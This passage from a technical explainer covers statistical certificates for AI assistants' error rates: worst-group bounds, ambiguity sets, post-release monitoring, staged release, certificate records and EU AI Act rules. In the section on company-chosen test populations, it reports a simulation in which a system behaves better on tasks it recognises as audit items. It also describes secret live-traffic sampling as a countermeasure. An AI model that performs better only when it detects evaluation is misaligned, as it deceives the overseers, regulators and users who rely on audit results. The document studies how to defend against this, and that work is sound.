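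Jin and colleagues then compared the sizes of two shifts. *Covariate shift* is the typical difference between the sites' average characteristics, measured in standard deviations. *Conditional shift* is the difference in results that remains after the adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of the variation that the characteristics don't explain. Covariate shift was larger in most comparisons. When they built intervals assuming it was always larger, the intervals reached the 95% target for most of the 25 hypotheses.

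They attribute this to many small chance events that push a repeated experiment away from the original in all directions at once. Recorded characteristics then shift about as much as unrecorded ones, so the size of the recorded shift indicates the size of the unrecorded one.

The evaluator could use the same rule. Suppose requests in less common languages rise from 10% to 16% of the total after release, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations. Reweighting the error rates from the earlier example, 1.5% and 6.5%, gives an overall error rate of 2.3%. Individual errors have a standard deviation of 13.9 percentage points around those rates. If the conditional shift is also at most 0.2, it adds at most 2.8 points, for a limit of 5.1%. This step uses the mean and standard deviation formula again, with a chi-square radius of 0.2², or 0.04, so the rule in effect uses the ungraded logs to set the radius.

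It is doubtful that the rule would work for an AI product. Jin and colleagues limit their interpretation to settings where researchers try to keep everything the same. Their counterexample is a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people, and a launch in a new country is more like that example. Sampling noise may also explain part of the agreement. One of the projects typically had about 175 participants per site in an experiment, so two samples from the same population would differ by about 0.1 standard deviations on either measure. Nobody seems to have tested the rule on language models' error rates.

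### Ways to choose a radius

The simplest method starts with groups the evaluator can identify, such as the speakers of each language. She sets α to the smallest group's share of the pilot requests and assumes that the unnamed groups she cares about are no smaller. The bound depends heavily on which groups she lists. If the smallest has 8% of the requests, her CVaR bound is 25%, but adding a group with 2% makes the bound vacuous. She should therefore fix the list before she sees any errors, or she will be tempted to drop the smallest group.

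Duchi and Namkoong instead give two rules of thumb for choosing the radius, both based on how each radius performs on held-out data. In one of their simulations, they tuned the settings on 100 examples from a moderately unusual group. The resulting model also did well on a much rarer group that never appeared in the training data, with little loss of average performance.

These rules choose a radius for training, so they pick the one whose model does best on the held-out groups. A certificate needs a different criterion, such as the smallest radius at which the bound covers every held-out group's error rate. If the evaluator's only outcome is whether an answer is right or wrong, the suggested split by outcome won't work, because the group of wrong answers has an error rate of 100%. She could split by date, region or prompt length instead.

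Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, look for such splits more systematically. They consider many directions in which the inputs might shift, take the part of the data that lies furthest along each one, and choose a radius large enough to protect those parts. Their method produces sets of possible answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability, but the idea carries over to error rates. Suppose the longest 10% of prompts have an error rate of 3%. The requests themselves have a chi-square divergence of 9 from the pilot's. To cover their error rate, though, the evaluator needs a radius of only

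(0.03 − 0.02)² / (0.02 × 0.98) = 0.005.

This much smaller radius protects her only if the real shift resembles one of the directions she tried.

If she has graded data from before and after earlier changes, she can apply the same formula to each change and keep the largest result. For example, when a launch raised the error rate from 2% to 3.5%, the radius needed was 0.011. Jin and colleagues similarly used earlier experiments at the same sites to estimate how large the conditional shift usually is relative to the covariate shift, and their intervals had close to 95% coverage. They also tried a KL ball with a radius taken from the data. Its intervals reached the target coverage too, but they were much wider, because the ball allows for a shift in the worst possible direction and the real shifts were rarely in that direction.

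A radius estimated from whole populations limits the average error rate of a new population. It does not protect a 5% group within that population, so it does not support the evaluator's original promise.

### Leaving out one region at a time

She can test a radius on her own pilot by pretending that one part of it is new.

1. Fix the radius and decide what will count as a failure.
2. Remove one region and compute the bound from the others.
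3. Compare the bound with the error rate in the missing region.
4. Put the region back, repeat for every other region, and count the failures.

Suppose the pilot's 10,000 requests came from eight regions, and she is inclined to use a radius of 0.04, based on the change in Claude's use over three months. The last column shows the smallest chi-square radius that would have covered each region.

| Region left out | Requests | Errors | Error rate | Error rate elsewhere | Bound at radius 0.04 | Radius needed |
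|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 36 | 1.2% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 0 |
| B | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 0 |
| C | 1,500 | 24 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 0 |
| D | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0 |
| E | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.0003 |
| F | 700 | 21 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 0.006 |
| G | 500 | 17 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 0.011 |
| H | 300 | 30 | 10.0% | 1.8% | 4.4% | 0.40 |

The bound fails only for region H, where the error rate is more than twice the limit. A radius taken from broad usage categories was too small because it reflected how often people ask for each kind of help, not how well the model serves them.

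The CVaR bound for 5% groups never fails. With region H left out, the bound is 35%, far above the region's 10% error, so she learns little except that the bound is conservative for whole regions.

Small regions make the count uncertain. Region G passes with 17 errors in 500 requests, but its true error rate could be as high as 5.1% at 95% confidence, above its bound of 4.7%. If she counts a pass only when the upper confidence limit is below the bound, region G fails too. That rule suits a certificate better, but under it a region with very few graded requests will fail almost regardless of how good the model is.

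A radius of 0.40 would have covered all eight measured error rates. It gives a bound of 10.9% for the pilot as a whole, or 11.6% after allowing for sampling error in the overall error rate. That is far more useful than 63%, but only groups that make up at least 71% of the requests are guaranteed to be in the ball.

### From eight regions to the ninth

If she raises the radius to 0.40 after seeing the table, the absence of failures is no longer evidence that the radius is large enough, because she chose it to eliminate them. She needs either new regions or an argument about how the next region relates to the first eight.

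One such argument uses only ranks. If the nine regions are equally likely to come in any order, the chance that the ninth has the highest measured error rate is at most one in nine. So she can predict with 89% confidence that the ninth region's rate won't exceed 10%, the highest so far. For 95% confidence she would need 19 earlier regions. This prediction doesn't involve a radius, but a radius becomes useful if the developer replaces the model. For a new model with an average error rate of 1%, a radius of 0.40 gives a limit of 7.3%, provided the new model's errors are no more concentrated in particular regions than the old one's.

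She could instead treat each region as a trial of a radius fixed in advance. One failure in eight trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 47% in future regions. With no failures, the upper limit would still be 31%, and she would need 59 regions without a failure to bring it below 5%. Kaur applies the same calculation to safety tests, where 520 prompts with no harmful answers give an upper limit of 0.57% on the rate of harm. The evaluator accumulates trials much more slowly because each one is a whole population, so grading another 100,000 requests from the same eight regions would make each row of the table more precise but add no trials.

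Even 59 successes would not prove that the bound holds for the next region. The trials aren't fully independent, since any two of the bounds share most of their data. Jin and colleagues' results have the same limitation on a larger scale, because their 1,260 ordered pairs of sites come from only 36 populations.

The more serious problem is that companies don't launch in regions in random order. They tend to start where they expect the product to work and where early adopters are waiting. Anthropic describes its early adopters as people with technical, high-value uses, and more casual users arrive later. The reasons a company left the ninth region until ninth may also make it harder than any of the first eight, in which case the one-in-nine calculation is too optimistic.

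## Covering users who are missing from the test data

A larger radius cannot extend the evaluator's certificate to people whose requests never appeared in the pilot. To protect them, she can add their requests to the test set, use an ambiguity set that includes requests absent from the pilot, monitor the error rate after release, or restrict what the assistant answers and who can use it. Each option relies on an assumption that the pilot data cannot confirm.

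### Adding the missing users to the test set

The smallest group share α is a share of the test distribution, which the evaluator chooses. If Tamil makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains about ten in Tamil, and the limit on error for a group that small is 100%. If the evaluator grades 500 Tamil requests and 9,500 others, Tamil makes up 5% of the test data.

Suppose the error rate is 6% in Tamil and 2% elsewhere. The new test set would contain about 30 errors in Tamil and 190 in other languages, or 2.2% overall. The upper confidence limit is 2.46%, and dividing it by 0.05 gives an upper limit of 49% on the error rate for Tamil speakers and every other group that makes up 5% of the new test distribution. The table shows the effect of other choices.

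| Tamil requests among 10,000 | Ball's limit for a group of that share | Limit from the Tamil requests alone | Half-width of the 95% interval for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | at least 26% | 0.27 points |
| 100 | 100% | 11.5% | 0.28 points |
| 500 | 49% | 8.1% | 0.28 points |
| 2,000 | 15% | 6.9% | 0.31 points |

Since she knows which requests are in Tamil, she can compute a much lower limit from those requests alone, and should report that limit for Tamil speakers as a whole. The ball is still useful for unlabelled groups whose requests are spread across several parts of the test set, such as people who switch between Tamil and English. It doesn't cover a dialect group that sends a fifth of the Tamil requests, because that group makes up only 1% of the test set. For such groups, she can treat the 500 Tamil requests as a separate test distribution, which gives a limit of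 8.1%/0.2, or about 40%.

Adding one language reduces precision for the other users very little. Adding ten, with 500 requests each, would take up half the sample and widen the interval for the ordinary mix from ±0.27 to ±0.39 percentage points. The overall error rate would also rise to 4%, and a group with 5% of the traffic would shrink to about 2.5% of the test set, so a single ball around the whole test set would give that group a vacuous limit. A separate ball around the 5,000 ordinary requests avoids this. With 100 errors among them, the limit for 5% groups is 47%, slightly above the original 45%.

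To estimate the error rate on real traffic, she has to weight each language by its true share. Each of the 500 Tamil requests then gets a weight of only 1/50, which adds almost no noise. Large weights are dangerous because a few unlucky errors could distort the estimate. If English made up 80% of traffic but only 8% of the test set, for example, each English request would count ten times.

Adding requests from missing groups relies on those requests resembling the ones real users will send. If no Tamil speakers took part in the pilot, the developer has to recruit some or translate existing requests. Translations keep the pilot's topics, and paid testers may write more carefully than customers do. And she can add only the groups she has thought of.

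### Sets that admit new requests

Some of the training methods described earlier use Wasserstein balls, which limit how far probability can move. Blanchet and colleagues compare this movement to shifting a pile of sand into a hole, where the effort depends on how far each part travels. The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the lowest average distance that probability must travel to turn P into Q. Moving 1% of the probability a distance of 3 adds 0.03 to that average, whether or not the destination occurred in the pilot.

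The resulting bound requires a limit on how quickly the loss can change. The loss has *Lipschitz constant* K if moving a request a distance d never changes its loss by more than Kd. If requests move a distance r on average, the average loss can rise by at most Kr, so

average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + K × r.

If the average severity is 0.05, K is 0.2 and the radius is 0.3, the limit is 0.11, even if none of the pilot requests occur again.

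For some linear models, Blanchet and colleagues give an exact version in which K is a norm of the model's weights. Their distance puts two examples infinitely far apart if their right answers differ. The ball therefore includes users who phrase a question differently but not users who need a different answer, so it still leaves out the British users who need 999 if the pilot had no such users.

Right-or-wrong scores have no finite K when a correctly answered request can lie arbitrarily close to one the model gets wrong, because the loss then jumps from 0 to 1 over almost no distance. The evaluator could get a bound by assuming a minimum gap, m, between the two kinds of request. Moving a share s of requests from right to wrong then uses at least s × m of the radius r, so the error rate can rise by at most r/m. With a radius of 0.01 and a gap of 0.1, her 2% error rate could rise to at most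 12%. But changing one digit of a dose, or "can" to "can't", may be enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one, and nobody can verify the gap by testing every request near the ones in the sample.

Text also has no natural distance. The evaluator could measure distances between embeddings, but two requests with almost the same embedding can have very different losses, which makes K very large. An estimate of K from pairs of test requests may be far too low, because the sample may not include the steepest changes in loss.

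*Lévy-Prokhorov* sets let every request move a distance of up to d, and let a share ρ of requests move anywhere. With ρ = 0, the set is a Wasserstein ball that limits the largest movement instead of the average, and with d = 0 it is the full total variation ball. For a loss between 0 and 1, the average can rise by at most Kd + ρ. If K is 0.2, d is 0.1 and ρ is 1%, the average severity of 0.05 could therefore rise to at most 0.08. Like the earlier limit for new requests, this limit applies to the average over everyone and doesn't protect a group whose requests are all far from the pilot's.

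Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use these sets to choose how many possible labels a classifier should return so that the right one is among them 90% of the time. When they added noise to images, a Lipschitz constant estimated from data made the sets too large, so they used 2, which was enough to reach 90% in their tests. A constant chosen this way describes the shifts they tried and gives no guarantee for others.

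They also tested on wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Suitable values of d and ρ gave 90% coverage with about 7 of the 182 possible labels. But they found those values using labelled photographs from the new cameras, and they leave automatic estimation to future work.

Later work tested shifts larger than the chosen values of d and ρ allow for. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) set d and ρ using the mildest of five levels of image corruption. Its most reliable method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels of noise, blur and fog, but lost it as the corruption grew. A version based on DRO kept its guarantee under stronger corruption, partly by returning all 1,000 possible labels, which it did in 34% of trials even with mild blur.

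### Shifts with a named cause

The analyst can specify which facts about the population might change, and by how much, instead of specifying a distance. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* does this by changing the log-odds of recorded attributes. In the earlier example of coding, translation and medical requests, raising the log-odds of a medical request by 1 increases the share of medical requests from 10% to 23% and the overall error rate from 3.3% to 5.7%.

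With many attributes, searching for the worst combination of changes by reweighting is slow and noisy. The paper therefore approximates the loss after a change of size δ by

average loss + δ × g + ½ × δ² × h.

For a single yes-or-no attribute, g is the attribute's covariance with the loss, and h is the covariance of the loss with the attribute's squared distance from its mean. In the medical example, g is 1.67 percentage points and h is 1.34, which gives 5.6% for δ = 1, close to the exact answer.

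The team tested the method on a classifier of artificial face images, letting 31 parameters change by up to a fixed total amount. Over 100 simulations, the worst shifts the method found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average, and the approximation predicted 86.3%. Reweighting found a less harmful shift in 96% of the simulations.

These sets are useful when the evaluator fears that a rare kind of request will become common, and they avoid many of the implausible groups in an f-divergence ball. But every distribution in them has the same support as P, so they cannot cover a language missing from the pilot. The team also warns that the worst case will look too good if the analyst leaves out a change that matters.

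### Testing after release

Grading a random sample of real requests after release requires no assumption about how new users differ from old ones. But the evaluator will keep checking the results, and Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that an ordinary fixed-sample test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

A sequential test allows for this. Suppose she has promised Tamil speakers an error rate of at most 10% and wants to know quickly whether it is really 20%.

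1. Start with a score of 1.
2. For each wrong answer, multiply the score by 0.2/0.1, which is 2.
3. For each right answer, multiply it by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.
4. Raise the alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the true error rate is 10%, the expected score stays at 1 after each multiplication, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check the score after every answer and stop whenever she likes. If the true rate is 20%, the logarithm of the score grows by 0.044 per answer on average, so she needs about 70 graded answers for the score to reach 20.

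This is an ideal case, because she guessed the new error rate correctly. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a test that needs no such guess. It uses an upper confidence limit on the error rate before release and a series of lower limits on the error rate since release, computed as graded answers arrive. The lower limits all hold at once with the chosen confidence. The alarm sounds when a lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. If there is a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is wrong and a 2.5% chance that any of the lower limits is wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

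The test ignores harmless shifts. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set the alarm to go off if the error rate rose by ten points. Slightly moving and distorting the digits was the only corruption that consistently set it off, although it looked to a person like the mildest change.

Their guarantee also holds if the population keeps drifting, but it then covers the average error rate since release, so a long period of low error can hide a recent rise. If the error rate is 2% for 10,000 graded answers and then jumps to 4%, the average doesn't pass 3% until after another 10,000 answers. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) tests the current error rate instead. The paper still cautions that its safety assurances are limited because nobody can predict the next shift.

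#### When nobody can identify the group

An evaluator needs far more graded answers if she cannot tell which requests come from the group. Suppose the group sends 1% of requests and has an error rate of 20% instead of the promised 10%, while everyone else has an error rate of 2%. The overall rate is then 2.18% instead of 2.08%, and even an ideal test needs about 124,000 graded answers to detect the difference. If she had expected the group's error rate to be 2%, like everyone else's, about 37,000 would be enough. If she could recognise the group, she could test the promised 10% rate by waiting for about 7,000 requests and grading only the 70 or so that came from it.

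These figures also assume that she knows the old error rate exactly. With 200 errors in 10,000 pilot requests, the upper limit on that rate at 97.5% confidence is 2.29%, which is above 2.18%. A test against that limit has at most a 2.5% chance of raising the alarm, however many answers she grades. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed threshold, such as 2.08%, which avoids this problem, but she would still need as many labels.

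In Farran's experiments, a monitor that checks whether predicted probabilities remain accurate also took substantially longer to detect changes confined to part of the data. The evaluator does better to run a separate test for each group she can recognise. With twenty languages, she can divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among them, and an ideal test then needs about 135 graded answers per language instead of 70.

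*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models. The monitor ignores changes in the overall default rate and checks whether the model still separates risky loans from safe ones. An evaluator who has fitted a model of conditional error could similarly check whether errors still follow the pattern it predicts, but this would reveal a hidden group only if the group's errors disturbed that pattern.

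#### Fewer human labels

Automated graders can reduce the number of answers that people have to check. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) average a machine's grades over many answers and correct that average using a few answers that also have true labels. A poor grader makes the test slower but doesn't increase the permitted chance of a false alarm.

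They tested this on a small question-answering model, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled questions at each step. From step 200 they introduced questions that the model could not answer, and its average error rate crossed the limit at step 280. A test using only true labels raised the alarm at about step 530. Adding machine grades moved the alarm up to about step 500, or about step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The improvement is useful but modest, and by default the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor.

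An alarm also comes only after people have received wrong answers. If the evaluator grades 1% of all requests, the 70 graded answers from Tamil speakers represent about 7,000 answers given to them, of which about 1,400 were wrong.

### Declining unfamiliar requests

The assistant can avoid some of those errors by declining requests unlike those in the test set or passing them to a person. Suppose 5% of requests after release are new, and a filter stops 90% of them along with 2% of the familiar ones. About 0.5% of the requests the assistant answers are then new. If the mix of familiar requests stays the same as in the pilot, the limit on the overall error rate among answered requests is 2.8%, compared with 7.1% without the filter.

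When people send only new requests, the assistant declines 90% of their requests and may get all the others wrong. The filter blocks most of the wrong answers they could otherwise get, but it leaves them with almost no service. If the loss counts a refusal as a failure, the limit on their error rate is still 100%.

The error bound depends on how many unfamiliar requests the filter misses. A filter is easiest to check when its rule uses a recorded attribute. For example, the assistant could answer only in languages for which the evaluator has graded enough requests. If she tries 29 requests in an excluded language and the filter stops them all, she can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses at most 10% of requests in that language. This test doesn't measure how often the filter misses other kinds of unfamiliar request.

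The model's own confidence is a less reliable signal. In their image experiment, Long and colleagues also tested an ordinary confidence threshold, chosen on clean images so that the labels above it would include the right one 90% of the time. Those labels included the right one 87% of the time with the mildest noise and only 50% with the strongest. A filter that declines requests below a confidence threshold could also fail, because the same confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy as it did on familiar data.

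Monitoring without labels has a similar weakness. As Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to images, the error rate exceeded its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a method using only unlabelled images raised none during the experiment. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) offers another label-free method, but Zhang and colleagues object that its guarantee depends on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate.

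None of this evidence concerns unfamiliar prompts, and noisy pictures may be easier or harder to recognise than an unfamiliar way of writing. For some failures, such as giving the wrong emergency number, the text of the request contains no warning.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people encounter a fault before the evaluator finds it, and it can also give her a better test distribution. If the company invites a random 1% of the people due to get access at the next stage, their requests are a sample from that stage's population. She can grade 10,000 of them and compute a new certificate that covers every group with at least 5% of that population's requests, including groups nobody has listed. No ball around the pilot distribution could give this guarantee for groups that the pilot left out.

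The company needs a list of the users missing from the test data, such as a waiting list or another product's customer list. The certificate also assumes that these users will use the assistant in the same way once everyone has it. But attackers may take an interest only after the full release, and people may learn new uses from each other.

She has no such list for a country where the company has no customers. There she can admit 61 users, grade one request from each, and widen access only if at most two answers are wrong. Passing this test shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate among such users is at most 10%. A model with a true error rate of 2% passes about 88% of the time, and one with an error rate of 20% almost never does. The first 61 users are likely to be early adopters, though, so she should keep a sequential test running as others join.

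## What a certificate can state

A buyer or regulator who reads the evaluator's certificate did not see her choose the group size or grade the answers, so she has to give them enough detail to repeat the calculation and tell which users it leaves out. For her pilot, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 3.1, with its system prompt, tools and settings |
| Loss and grader | 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one; two trained people graded each answer by written rules |
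| Test population | All requests in the pilot of 1–28 September 2026, which ran in 20 languages but not in Tamil |
| Sample | 10,000 requests chosen at random, with 200 wrong answers |
| Smallest group share | 5% of pilot requests |
| Class of groups | Any group of that size, whether or not anyone has identified it |
| Ambiguity set | Likelihood ratio of at most 20 (CVaR) |
| Limit and confidence | Error rate of at most 45%, with 95% confidence for all groups together |
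| Not covered | Smaller groups, requests that never occurred in the pilot, changes in the right answers, errors the graders missed |
| Valid until | 31 March 2027, or any earlier change to the model |

CVaR needs no radius. With a chi-square ball, she would have to state the radius, 19, and say that her definition of the divergence omits the factor of one half. The limit would be 67%.

The first row includes the prompt and tools because a change to either can change the answers. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a similar record for regulators and identifies the whole configuration by a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the configuration changes. A customer who reaches the model only through an interface can't compute the digest. For coding services, *CertClaim* (2026) describes a statistical test of whether the provider is serving the model it claims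 to serve. The paper's standard for such a test limits the chance of accusing an honest provider under any of the agreed settings, but doesn't by itself limit the chance that a substitute model passes.

The last row is what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a validity period, the time during which readers may rely on a finding unless a change to the system breaks the finding's assumptions first. A true claim about the September pilot stays true, but it becomes weaker evidence about current users as time passes. The evaluator has to choose the end date by judgement because her 10,000 grades don't show how fast users will change.

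### One sound claim and two overstated ones

Most people will read a single sentence instead of the full record. This one is sound:

> With 95% confidence, version 3.1 gave wrong answers to at most 45% of requests from every group that made up at least 5% of requests in the September pilot.

If the overall error rate is at most 2.25%, the 45% limit holds at once for every group the certificate covers, so 95% confidence does not mean that one group in twenty exceeds the limit. Nobody has found a group with an error rate of 45%, and there may not be one.

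The first overstated version changes only a few words:

> With 95% confidence, no group that makes up at least 5% of our users will get wrong answers more than 45% of the time.

A certificate based on pilot data relies on the unstated assumption that users after release come from groups that were large enough in the pilot, and that their requests and the right answers stay the same. If Tamil speakers join after release and become 5% of users, the pilot data are compatible with any error rate for them, up to 100%.

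The second keeps to the pilot but gives a much lower number:

> With 95% confidence, no group that made up at least 5% of pilot requests had an error rate above 8.2%.

The 8.2% comes from the earlier comparison of common and less common languages. It relies on an unstated assumption that everyone within each category gets equally good answers. If all 135 errors in common languages came from one dialect group with 500 requests, that group's error rate would be 27%. The claim is sound if she limits it to groups that differ from the rest only in their mix of the two categories.

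### When the company chooses the test population

A company that wants a certificate has an incentive to choose an easy test population. deVadoss simulated this with 500 deployments. Each mixed eight kinds of task in random proportions, and each kind had a failure rate between 1% and 12%. The auditor tested the system on 400 tasks from the company's declared mix and certified it if it failed at most 11, which puts the upper confidence limit below the permitted 5%.

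Companies that declared the true mix of tasks had a 2.3% chance of passing. They could raise that chance to 48% without changing the system by overstating the share of tasks with failure rates of 5% or less. The true failure rate was above 5% in 421 of the 500 deployments, and for those the chance of a wrongful certificate rose from 0.2% to 45.7%.

A worst-group limit still holds under some misreporting, but for fewer groups. Suppose medical questions make up 10% of real requests but only 2% of the test. Because they are five times as common in real requests, a certificate for groups that make up at least 5% of the test is guaranteed to cover only groups that make up at least 25% of real requests. If the developer leaves medical questions out of the test, the certificate doesn't protect people who ask only medical questions.

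deVadoss proposes charging companies a penalty based on the squared difference between the declared mix and the real one. With the penalty's weight set at ten times the value of a certificate, wrongful certificates became about as rare as under honest declarations. No finite penalty removes the incentive entirely, because halving a small misstatement roughly halves the benefit but cuts the penalty to a quarter. The scheme also needs someone, such as a cloud platform, who can observe the real traffic. And it compares only the listed kinds of task, so a developer who tested medical questions in standard English and left out those in a dialect would pay nothing extra.

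A system that behaves better during an audit can pass even when the mix of tasks is fair. In another simulation, the system failed on 6% of real tasks but 2.4% of those it recognised as part of the audit. When it recognised all of them, it passed the audit 74% of the time. When the auditor secretly chose tasks from live traffic and graded them afterwards, it passed 0.2% of the time. To prove that she did not pick the tasks after seeing the results, the auditor can publish a cryptographically sealed list of her choices in advance and open it later. This approach fails if the company controls the grading.

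deVadoss tested no real system, and invented all the failure rates. The simulations give an idea of how much a company could gain by misreporting, but they are no evidence of how often companies do it.

### Named groups need their own tests

An accurate average can still hide a high failure rate in a known group. deVadoss calculated the chance of passing the same 400-task audit when a group with 1% of tasks fails 15% of the time, three times the permitted rate, and the rest fail 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is only 2.13%, so the system passes 85% of the time. With 1,600 tasks it passes almost every time, because a larger sample measures the average more precisely and the average is below the 5% limit. At these failure rates, the group could make up as much as 23% of tasks before the average reached 5%.

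A worst-group limit would have made the lack of evidence obvious. Even if the system had handled all 400 tasks correctly, the upper limit on the error rate for groups making up 1% of tasks would have been 92% at the same confidence level.

For a group the auditor can name, a separate test is much better. By deVadoss's calculation, a system with a 2% failure rate in the group needs a test of 312 of the group's tasks to have an 80% chance of passing. A random sample would need about 31,200 tasks to include that many from a group that makes up 1% of tasks. deVadoss treats the larger number as the sample size the guarantee requires, but an auditor who can recognise the group's members and sample them directly needs only 312. The auditor must also fix the list of groups before seeing any results. Otherwise the company can look for a way to divide people so that every group passes.

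### Questions for the reader of a certificate

1. With right-or-wrong grades and one answer per request, is the limit at least as high as the error rate divided by α? If a model with a 2% error rate comes with a promise of 10% for every 5% group, the evaluator must have restricted the groups somewhere.
2. When did she choose the group size or radius, and why? Between radii of 0.04 and 19, the evaluator's chi-square bound rises from 4.8% to 63%, so someone who chooses afterwards can get almost any number in between. A good reason does not depend on the errors. In the warfarin data, Li and colleagues set α to 5% because that was the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.
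3. How small a group does the radius cover? A radius of 0.04 may sound like protection against changes in the user base, but it is guaranteed to cover only groups that make up at least 96% of the population.
4. Do the recorded attributes pick out the people most likely to be harmed? If unusual spelling confuses the model, a limit for groups defined by language and topic can miss people who write English as a second language.
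5. Does the test population resemble the users? Li and colleagues cite a figure that fewer than 5% of participants in cancer trials funded by the US National Cancer Institute were non-white. A certificate for 5% groups based on such a population might not cover non-white patients even as a single group.
6. How many people sent the test requests? A limit that treats one person's requests as independent may be too low.
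7. How many times did the company try? deVadoss simulated companies that came back for 24 audits, with about three in ten of their systems exactly at the prohibited failure rate. When every audit used the same standard regardless of earlier attempts, 23% of companies got at least one wrongful certificate.
8. Did people check a sample of the answers that an automated grader passed? Dividing by α magnifies every error the grader missed.
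9. Did a fitted model find the worst group? A low estimate may only mean that the model ranked the requests badly.

A certificate can pass all nine checks and still have a limit too high to be useful, as the evaluator's 45% may be. The reader then at least knows that the test did not rule out a group with a high error rate.

### What official rules and guidance ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers voluntary guidance. Its *New Report*, which announces a 2026 publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, identifies three common faults in benchmark results: unstated assumptions, confusion between different kinds of performance, and inaccurate estimates of uncertainty. The first overstated claim above leaves its assumptions unstated, and a company that presents an average as a promise to every group confuses two kinds of performance. NIST's *Towards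 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a companion draft about running automated benchmarks on language models.

The European Union's AI Act has more detailed requirements, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, which may not include a general assistant like the evaluator's. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's July 2026 text, requires test data to be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and to have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is meant to serve. Providers must also look for harmful biases and identify gaps in the data. *Article 15* requires them to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and *Article 13* requires the instructions to include performance for specific groups "when appropriate".

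*Annex IV* requires more detail in the technical documentation: the system's version, the main characteristics of the test data, signed and dated test reports, and the degree of accuracy for specific groups of intended users. These items cover several rows of the evaluator's record.

None of these provisions requires a confidence level, a minimum group share or an error limit for unlisted groups. deVadoss also criticises the Act for setting no confidence level or expiry date for claims of conformity. The duty to look for biases comes closest to protecting unlisted groups, because Article 10 does not confine it to a fixed list. To meet this duty, a provider could plausibly search for such groups with a fitted model or embeddings, but the article doesn't require the provider to publish a limit on those groups' error rates.

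The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet in force. In 2026 the European Union postponed them until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes biometrics, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that already have their own safety laws. The same amendment lets smaller companies submit simplified documentation. It also lets providers of AI systems outside the high-risk class process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain harmful biases and no other data will do. Under strict safeguards, an evaluator could use such data to test a model on named groups whose members she cannot otherwise identify.

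Technical standards could fill in the missing statistical details. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Until others follow, a provider can voluntarily state a worst-group limit, which would fit under the "limitations in performance" that Annex IV already requires.
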